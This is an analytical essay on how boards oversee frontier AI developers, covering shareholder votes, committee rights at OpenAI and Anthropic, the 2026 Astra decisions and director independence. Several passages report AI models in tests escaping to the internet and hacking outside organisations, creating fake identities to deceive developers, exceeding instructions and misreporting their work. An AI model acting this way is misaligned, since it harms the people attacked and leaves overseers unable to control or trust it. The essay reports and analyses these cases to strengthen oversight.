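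| What the 2026 proposal asked Alphabet for | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| A report on water use and AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% |
| An assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| A report on the data used to train AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |

The founders' control explains why none of these proposals could pass, but not why the one on the charter got so much less support than the ones on data and misinformation. Outside investors were more than three times as likely to vote for a report on training data as for the charter proposal. They may regard the division of work among committees as a matter for the board. Some may also have thought that the new risk committee had already met the request, or seen little point in giving more work to the busiest committee.

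Alphabet probably did not create its risk committee because of this proposal. The settlement papers show that it had agreed to create the committee by the end of May 2025 to end the antitrust case, and the charter it adopted omits the one thing the proposal asked for. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests instead that this was the only proposal that influenced the company, since Alphabet created the committee before the vote and then cited it in reply.

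The low vote could also keep the subject off future ballots. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a company can exclude a repeated proposal if it won less than 5% of the vote the first time, and the threshold rises after later votes. This proposal won 3.73%, though its estimated 11.5% among other shareholders would have met the first threshold. Insiders' votes therefore determine whether outside investors can soon raise a proposal again, as well as whether it passes.

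Shareholders are using this route less in general. Henderson and Smith count about 300 proposals voted on at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 43% fewer than in 2024.

Investors at the other companies have mostly asked for information. The ballot for Microsoft's December 2025 meeting included requests for reports on its oversight of AI data and on the risk of censorship in generative AI (Microsoft, 2025). At Meta's latest meeting, a proposal on overseeing the use of data in AI won 10.2% of the vote and one on data protection and chatbots won 6.6%, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Mark Zuckerberg's voting power limits what such proposals can achieve there. Amazon's shareholders rejected every shareholder proposal in 2026, including requests for a report on data centres and for an independent board chair, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS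 Growth*.

### Which placement works best

Having the full board oversee AI suits a company whose whole business depends on it. Safety decisions at Alphabet also affect spending, competition and products, and a director who hears only about safety may not see what a delay would cost or why managers resist one. Boards seldom create committees for particular lines of business, partly because such a committee would be tempted to run the business. Microsoft's board, for example, has no committee for cloud services or Windows.

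The full board also has less time for detail, and three of Alphabet's ten directors are the founders and the chief executive. Alphabet's independent directors meet without management at every regular board meeting, which reduces the problem. The greater weakness is that nobody has a written duty to prepare. If ten directors share responsibility for reading a long safety report, each can assume that someone else has done so closely. SHARE's complaint that the arrangement "diffuses accountability" seems right to that extent.

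An audit committee meets often, has independent members, and is used to questioning specialists without their managers present, all of which AI oversight needs. But it also has many other duties. Alphabet's audit committee has 17 numbered responsibilities, from hiring the auditors to reviewing the use of financial swaps, and it must review earnings every quarter. These tasks have deadlines, and regulators or investors notice at once if the committee misses one. A discussion of what a model might do next year has no deadline, so it is the easiest item to postpone.

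A dedicated committee has the most time for AI and can recruit members who understand it. The best-known evidence against relying on committees comes from *Death by Committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021), which studied a very large sample of public companies from 1996 to 2010. Their boards had three or four committees on average. The paper found that giving committees formal authority can impair communication among directors and hurt company performance.

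This could happen with AI. Three directors might spend two days on the tests of a new model while the other seven hear a ten-minute summary. If the three then recommend a delay, the others must choose between colleagues whose reasons they only partly understand and a chief executive they hear from at every meeting. Many would side with the chief executive, and a committee without power of its own would lose the argument.

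The finding is some evidence but not conclusive, because the sample ends long before boards had to think about frontier AI, and a company's performance does not measure harm to outsiders. A committee that stopped a dangerous but profitable model would look like a failure by that measure. Companies can also limit the damage to communication. Alphabet already lets any director attend any committee's meetings, and a board could require the committee to circulate its full papers before a vote.

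For companies as diversified as these four, the most sensible arrangement is probably to split AI oversight between the full board and a risk committee. The full board would keep AI strategy, and the risk committee, with at least some members who are not on the audit committee, would have a written duty to examine severe risks from the most capable models. Because that duty is narrower than overseeing all AI, the committee would be less likely to drift into running products or spend its time on individual chatbot complaints.

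Alphabet is closer to this than its 2026 vote suggests. Its committee can already investigate and has a budget for advisers. The committee's charter would need to name severe AI risks and include an exception to the rule that excludes whatever the full board oversees, and the committee might need one or two new members. The charter requires the committee to review its terms at least once a year and recommend changes to the board, which could adopt them without a shareholder vote.

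## Who may decide what: training, internal use and release

Alphabet's risk committee can read any internal test result but cannot stop a release. OpenAI's committee can stop one, at least on paper. Directors can have five decision rights, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the directors do nothing.

| Right | What the directors can do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Learn about a decision, before or after managers make it | The decision stands |
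| To be consulted | Give their view before managers decide | Managers decide without it |
| To approve | Allow or refuse a step before managers take it | The step does not happen |
| To halt | Stop a step that is about to happen or has begun | The step goes ahead |
| To reverse | Undo a decision that has already taken effect | The decision stays in effect |

The rights to be informed and consulted let directors give their views, while the other three give them power over the decision. A committee can hold different rights over different decisions. At a frontier developer, the most important decisions are whether to start or scale up a training run, use a model inside the company, release it, withdraw it, or change the safety framework. Changing the framework can matter more than any single release, because whoever controls it can change the thresholds that every later model has to meet.

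### Approval and veto

A right to halt is a veto, and it is weaker than a right to approve whenever directors are late, divided or badly informed.

Suppose a developer plans twelve releases in a year and its committee has time to study eight of them properly. If every release needs the committee's approval, the other four wait. If the committee has only a veto, those four go out even though no director has studied them. Similarly, if a committee of four splits evenly, the release is blocked when it needs approval but goes ahead when the committee has only a veto.

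Managers can also get around a veto by telling the committee late, or not at all. That is much harder if the company needs the committee's approval before a launch, because launching without it is an obvious breach. Managers could still win approval with a misleading report.

Requiring approval can also delay harmless products, and directors who know a launch is waiting for them may sign without reading much. Managers may describe new models as "updates" to avoid the process. A sensible compromise is to require approval only for models that cross a capability threshold. A riskier one is to treat the committee's silence as consent after a set period, such as ten days, which leaves the committee with only a veto.

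### OpenAI's chain of decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI had begun to rewrite this version but was still using it when it decided what to do with its Astra models in August and September 2026.

Staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff who advise on severe risks. The group judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. If the model has reached either threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can then ask for more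 tests or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a more limited launch.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. He or his delegate also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group.

Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from management. The power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to the full board. OpenAI wrote this rule before it separated the Foundation from the Group, so the framework does not specify which of their boards can overrule the chief executive.

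The committee has stronger rights under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, including the power to halt a release. Combining the two documents gives this picture:

| Decision | Who decides | What directors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or scaling up training | Managers; development must stop at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The committee reviews and asks for reports; its power to stop a run is unclear |
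| Internal use | The chief executive or a delegate, if the framework covers the system | The same as for training |
| Public release | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | The committee can halt it and has "an effective approval right" through an unpublished contract; the board can reverse it |
| Withdrawal | The chief executive or a delegate; the advisory group can handle urgent cases on a fast track | The board can reverse the decision to release |
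| Changing the framework | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | The committee was to approve the framework under OpenAI's 2024 plans, but version 2 does not include this step |

Public release is the only decision over which the committee clearly has more than a right to review. But the strength of its approval right depends on what happens under the contract if a model is ready to launch and the committee has not answered. If the model can launch anyway, the committee has only a veto, whatever the contract calls it.

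The committee also has a weaker role in changing the rules than OpenAI's 2024 announcement suggested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal-compliance document, requires managers to present material changes to that document to the SSC "for oversight", and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, but nothing requires managers to consult the committee before a change takes effect.

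The two frameworks also define serious harm differently. The legal one covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would meet the legal threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's. The legal document still refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides.

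### Anthropic's chain of decisions

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans based on it can go ahead. Directors do not have to be involved in these decisions. Having a second decision-maker is a modest improvement on OpenAI's rule, provided the officer is willing to resist the chief executive.

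The exception is when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' models unavoidably create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both explicitly approve the company's Risk Report, and Anthropic cannot treat silence from either as consent.

Suppose a new Claude model would be useful to criminal hackers and Anthropic cannot make its safeguards as strong as it would like. Managers point out that a rival already sells a model nearly as useful to hackers, so releasing Claude would change little. People in the security industry already make this kind of argument. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security Technology, said that open-weight models had similar abilities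 and that limiting legitimate customers' access only made defence harder.

The argument that releasing a model adds little risk when similar ones are already available can be correct. If criminals already have an equally good tool, withholding another mostly hurts the people trying to defend against them. But every developer can make the same argument about every other, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. Managers also have a commercial reason to find the argument convincing, so it makes sense to require the directors' approval for decisions that rely on it.

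OpenAI has a similar exception with different controls. It can adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework does not require directors to approve the change. A good framework would include both OpenAI's conditions, which make the exception harder to abuse, and Anthropic's rule, which makes it harder for managers to use alone.

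The effect of Anthropic's rule depends largely on who judges whether a case "relies heavily" on other companies' risks. If managers do, they could list a rival's model as one reason among several and conclude that they don't need approval. Sharma also asks who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how managers, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement. A simple fix would be to send every Risk Report to the board's safety and risk committee and let it decide whether the exception applies.

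### How the published frameworks score

Most developers' frameworks contain much less about directors than OpenAI's does. In their study of twelve frameworks from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver at 90% for board-level oversight, Anthropic at 25%, and the other nine companies at 10% or less.

The study scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, and gave quotations from the framework, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score. Readers can therefore check the scores, though the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

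The researchers graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. OpenAI scored 90% even though its framework gives the committee only a right to review decisions. The committee's power to halt releases comes mainly from the agreement with California. A company could probably earn a high mark by describing a well-organised committee that has no power to stop anything.

A low score can also understate a board's role. Microsoft is among the nine low scorers, although a published charter assigns "responsible artificial intelligence" to one of its board committees. Anthropic's 25% predates version 3 of its policy, so it may not reflect the current rules on when directors must approve. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, but its framework was stronger on managers' responsibilities than on directors'. It got 75% for having a senior officer dedicated to risk, where the median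 company scored zero.

Governance is the area where companies could most easily improve by copying each other. A company that matched the best framework on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. The gap is smaller for analysing risks, because even the best practices are underdeveloped. A company that copied all of them would score only 39%. But a company can quickly copy a description of a committee into its framework, which would raise its score whether or not the committee did anything.

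### Slowing Astra in August

OpenAI's decisions about Astra in 2026 are a better test because they involved a real model with a launch date. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

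The slowdown extended beyond Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that the models would behave as intended. Many Astra tasks still had to be moved to more secure systems.

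OpenAI's statement does not name the person who ordered the slowdown or mention the SSC. The committee may well have discussed the slowdown, since OpenAI had asked it to oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but there is no public record that it approved, requested or reviewed the decision.

The committee's absence from the record matters because the slowdown depended on a debatable reading of the framework. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it contains no such standard. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules. OpenAI could reasonably argue that these rules were the missing standard, but it published them in a blog post and judged its own compliance with them.

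If the committee had had a clear right to approve changes to the framework, it would have had to decide whether the new rules were strict enough before work on Astra continued. Because the committee had no such right, managers could fill the gap in the framework themselves, during the same weeks they needed it filled.

### Releasing Astra

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. Company officials told reporters the same day that the model needed additional safety measures before launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month.

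Under the framework, the decision to launch Astra belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The agreement with California gave the committee a chance to block the launch. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee reviewed the evidence, asked for changes or formally approved the launch. In 2024 it voluntarily disclosed that the committee had reviewed o1, a far less capable model. Saying whether the committee had reviewed Astra would not have given attackers any useful information.

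New evidence about GPT-6 Astra arrived within weeks. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a September 28 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In simulations, Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it described as real.

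A finding like this should raise the question of withdrawal, or at least of tighter restrictions. OpenAI's framework commits it to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. But it does not require managers to tell the committee about such evidence, and it sets no deadline for a decision. The board's power to reverse a release is of limited use if directors learn about the evidence from the news.

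### Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra back

On the day of the institute's report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Reports also said it failed to tell users what it had and had not done (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

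The decision hurt OpenAI commercially. The company announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. It isn't evidence about the committee, because the committee's part in the decision is undocumented and the public explanation came from a manager. A committee's power to halt a release matters most when managers want to go ahead, and in this case they did not.

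Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and making it so cautious that it gives up when the task gets difficult. The "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was therefore partly a judgement, and other managers under more commercial pressure might have set it elsewhere. The committee could hold managers to that bar next time only if someone wrote it down. Directors could then ask why a later model with the same score had passed.

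Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not be the one making it, because a company has too much to gain from releasing a model and its competitors may be less careful. A stronger committee would answer only part of this objection, since it could resist OpenAI's commercial pressure but would have no say over Anthropic or Google.

### A dangerous model that nobody releases

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not end the risk from it. According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model to build later versions. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions can do the same with the company's own engineers, who may give it access to more sensitive systems than any customer would. Jain told reporters that development should be safe both inside the company and when OpenAI releases a model to users, but the committee's clearest power covers only release.

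The Hugging Face attack happened entirely before release, during internal cybersecurity tests in which the models ran with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The committee therefore had no launch to halt. Muncaster reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model. A few days later, three of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and hacked outside organisations, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

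The agreement with California does not clearly let the SSC restrict a model's internal use, and OpenAI's framework covers such use only in part. It applies to significant agents that run only inside the company if they represent a substantial increase in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If the group decides that a system falls outside the framework, no Capabilities Report is required and the SSC may have nothing to review.

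The rules for covered models also vary by type of risk. If a model has High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model has High biological capability, OpenAI must have security controls during development, but it does not need safeguards against misuse until it releases the model externally.

The framework's rule for self-improvement is the weakest relative to the risk. A model reaches the High threshold if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework then requires only strong security controls, which mostly protect against theft and unauthorised access. Yet most of the benefit and much of the danger of such a model would come from its use inside OpenAI. The company could use it to speed up its research for a year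 without making a release decision.

The legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that models will get around human oversight, so it does not fill this gap.

Any right that depends on the company's own classification also fails if the classification is wrong. In an account reported by Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A committee with the right to approve internal use of "High" models would have learned nothing about this one if managers had not recognised the danger.

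### What directors could decide inside the company

Part-time directors cannot approve every experiment. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the riskiest work on its research systems, then reviewed the tasks one by one to decide which could resume. A board committee could not do that well, but it could approve the general rules for such work, as a bank's risk committee approves policies and leaves individual trades to the staff.

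One of OpenAI's new rules builds a duty to approve into daily operations. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee could insist that pausing remain the default and ask for regular counts of alarms, pauses and restarts.

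Some internal decisions are rare and important enough for directors to make themselves. One example is whether to restart the training run that OpenAI put on hold in August. It was a single decision, and no customer was expecting a product by a set date. The company could have required the committee's approval and agreed in advance what evidence of safe behaviour would be enough. Sharma recommends that companies specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause on a launch should record the reasons before the release.

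Approval would also be suitable the first time a Critical model gets access to the internet or to the company's main code. Both steps greatly increase the damage the model could do, and neither needs to happen at an hour's notice. Managers would object, sometimes correctly, that each approval slows down research, but limiting the requirement to models at or near the Critical threshold would keep the number of approvals small.

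A committee can also reverse a decision about internal use more easily than a decision to release a model, because no customers have built products on the model and staff can cut off its access the same day. But this only helps if the committee hears about a problem before the model is released.

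## Independence from executives and investors

A committee with the right to halt a release needs members who will use it when the chief executive wants to launch and investors are counting on the income. Companies call such members independent, which can mean at least four things: that a director does not work for the company, has no financial stake in it, owes the seat to someone other than the executives, or can oppose the executives without losing the seat. Stock-exchange rules on independence mainly concern employment and business ties.

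Many directors pass one of these tests and fail another. Yasmin Razavi, a venture investor on Anthropic's board, is not an employee, but preferred shareholders chose her. Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is harder to classify. He joined OpenAI's board in 2018, the year before Sam Altman became chief executive, voted to remove Altman in 2023 and is still a director. No other director has shown that they can oppose Altman and stay on the board. But D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI around the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website critical of OpenAI.

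### Directors who join after the chief executive

Chief executives rarely appoint directors outright, but they usually have a say in who joins the board. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures this influence as co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. If six of ten directors joined after the chief executive, co-option is 0.6, even when all six pass the stock exchange's independence test. The economists who studied banks' risk committees used the same share to measure a chief executive's power.

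In a sample of American companies in the S&P 1500 index between 1996 and 2010, an average of 69% of directors were formally independent and 47% were co-opted.

Coles and colleagues studied whether boards dismissed chief executives whose companies' shares had trailed the market over the previous year. Because companies often present dismissals as voluntary, the study counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out. At average co-option, poor returns made a forced exit clearly more likely. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, at 0.79, the link was almost two-thirds weaker, at 0.48 instead of 1.33 on the paper's scale. On a fully co-opted board, it nearly disappeared. The share of formally independent directors did not significantly affect the link.

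Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, with no closer tie between pay and results.

Loyalty is not the only possible explanation, because successful chief executives stay longer and so see more new directors join. Coles and colleagues controlled for tenure and also used a 2002 rule change, when the stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies without one had to recruit directors, who all joined after the chief executive, so a reform meant to make boards more independent also made them more co-opted. The results mostly held.

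The age cut-off is crude, since a 50-year-old who leaves for a better job counts as dismissed. In the same regressions, forced exits were more common overall when co-option was higher. Co-opted boards do remove chief executives, but those removals depend less on share performance.

Hasan and Miah (2025) reviewed 30 studies in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*. They report that companies with co-opted audit committees had more misstatements in their accounts. This is the finding closest to a safety committee's work, because both kinds of committee exist to challenge what management reports.

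Other studies in the review link co-option to higher research spending, and some researchers argue that loyal directors protect managers from pressure for quick results. An AI company could benefit from this protection if its chief executive wanted to delay a launch for safety and investors objected. Co-option gives the chief executive's judgement more weight, whether or not it favours safety.

The measure also works badly at companies run by a founder. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so every outside director there counts as co-opted, including those the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose.

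### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Only Toner had joined since Altman became chief executive, so co-option was about 0.17, far below the average in the Coles study. OpenAI was a nonprofit, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. McCauley later testified that she had believed it was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

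The outside directors had only half the votes, so they needed an insider's vote to act. Sutskever joined them, and on November 17 the four removed Altman as chief executive and took Brockman off the board. Brockman then resigned as president.

Investors couldn't overrule the board's decision to remove Altman, but they could put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, as Fortune (2024) reported. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had offered to create an AI project for them and any employees who left OpenAI, according to California Insider.

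McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Most of the staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his removal.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff mattered because it made leaving easy. Much of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. If the staff had moved, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with little value left.

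### What the law firm and the directors said

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not from concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

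WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in removing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They had decided quickly and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, told reporters that the review found the directors had acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

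The summary deserves some caution because the board that commissioned the review announced Altman's return as a director in the same statement, and the public has only the summary. Still, WilmerHale concluded that the former directors' public explanation for removing Altman was accurate.

In sworn testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner described "a pattern of behavior" that included keeping the board uninformed (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*,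 2026).

Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Quartz (2026) reported that he told the court his removal had blindsided him and the directors had given him little justification for it.

Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The decision to remove Altman was nonetheless rushed. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after the jury's verdict, but that did not settle whether the directors were right to remove Altman.

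The testimony makes WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety seem less important, because a board that doubts its chief executive's word can't rely on his account of a safety test either.

McCauley and Toner did not work for OpenAI, held no shares in it and voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, but they lost their own seats soon afterwards. They might have fared better with evidence they could show the staff, a successor whom employees would accept and a conversation with Microsoft beforehand, though talking to Microsoft early could also have given Altman's supporters time to stop them.

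The SSC would be asking for much less than the directors did in 2023. Employees are unlikely to resign over a two-week delay, and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that management had not pushed back against its two formal requests for a delay. A six-month halt to the company's main model would be a better comparison to the directors' action in 2023. Employees and investors also have more to lose now. At the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth $135 billion, while other investors and current and former employees together held 47%.

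### The rules since the restructuring

The California Attorney General's memorandum of October 2025 tries to secure several kinds of independence at once.

Under clause 8, directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The clause excludes "any other interest", including that of the OpenAI Foundation, itself a large stockholder in the Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake in the Group, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Even directors who serve only on the Foundation's board therefore oversee a charity that would have less to give away if halting a model hurt the share price, and clause 8 requires them to ignore that.

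A commercial argument can easily become an argument about the mission, which weakens the clause. At the Musk trial, OpenAI's side questioned Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, about the massive computing power that AI development requires. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A director who believes that the mission depends on OpenAI staying ahead, and that staying ahead takes revenue, could sincerely vote for a risky launch on mission grounds. It would be very hard to prove in court that the real motive was profit.

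Clause 10 keeps the SSC's chair off the Group's board. The chair, Kolter, can attend all the board's meetings and receives the information its directors get, but has no vote. The rule doesn't apply to the committee's other members. D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman sit on both boards, so if none of them has left the committee, Group directors hold three of its five seats.

Clause 14 calls for a "current" director to be the second who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had written that a director would "transition" to that role, which suggested that someone would leave the Group's board. Instead it recruited Paul Christiano, and nobody gave up a seat. The Delaware Department of Justice asked only for two such directors, so his appointment clearly meets its condition. Christiano is keeping his advisory job at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The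 OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Clause 15 requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the Group's own board decides whether a relationship is compromising.

In October 2025, Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argued that four of OpenAI Group's eight directors might not qualify as independent. Altman is an employee. Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth, according to research by two watchdog groups that Obsolete cites. If none of the four qualified, the board would have had no independent majority.

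### Who sits on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. The table is correct only if nobody has left the SSC since November 2025.

| Foundation director | Joined | Group's board | SSC | Other role or interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | 2023 | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner |
| Sam Altman | 2015, again in 2024 | Yes | No | OpenAI's chief executive; stakes in about nine companies that do business with it |
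| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Yes | Yes | Shares in Cerebras |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Yes | No | Former head of the Gates Foundation |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Former Sony executive |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Retired general |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Observer | Chair | Professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Yes | No | Runs an infrastructure investment firm |
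| David Vélez | 2026 | Yes | No | Chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank |
| Robin Vince | 2026 | Yes | No | Chief executive of the bank BNY |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | Observer | Yes | Adviser at a US government AI centre |

Nine of the eleven directors joined after Altman first became chief executive, so co-option is 0.82. That is about one standard deviation above the average in the Coles study. At that level, poor performance had much less effect on whether a chief executive kept the job. The figure probably overstates Altman's influence, because Taylor joined as part of the deal that ended the 2023 crisis and the attorneys general required a second separate director. But Altman has a vote on the Foundation's board, which elects its own new members.

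Altman has the largest outside holdings, which *OpenAI Report Card* puts at more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a company with which OpenAI has discussed buying power. Because of these interests, several directors gain when OpenAI grows, even if they own none of its shares, though this doesn't necessarily bias a decision about a particular model.

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two bankers joined while OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing, possibly in 2027. A listing would make OpenAI's directors subject to the exchanges' independence tests, but these are lenient towards the heads of large customers. Under the NYSE's 2% rule, a bank with $20 billion in revenue could buy up to $400 million of services a year from OpenAI and its chief executive could still count as independent.

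### Does the overlap matter?

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain's campaign, told Obsolete that the near-identical boards seriously weaken the Foundation's power to hire and fire the Group's directors. If the Group defied the committee, the Foundation's board could replace the Group's directors, but everyone voting except Kolter and Christiano, nine of the eleven, would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

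Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals.

OpenAI responds that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit. Directors who know the Group's plans can raise a safety problem before the company has spent money on a launch, and if they agree with the committee, they can order a halt themselves. Two hostile boards might spend weeks arguing over a contract while a dangerous model stayed in use.

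Todor Markov, another former employee, makes a better argument. He told Obsolete that the overlap between the two boards matters less because the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. They keep that duty when they sit on the Group's board. Proving a breach would still be hard without records of what they discussed.

The memorandum also requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the business helps teach directors when to put the charity first. Clause 16 is more useful because it makes committees of only independent directors responsible for executive pay and nominations to the Group's board.

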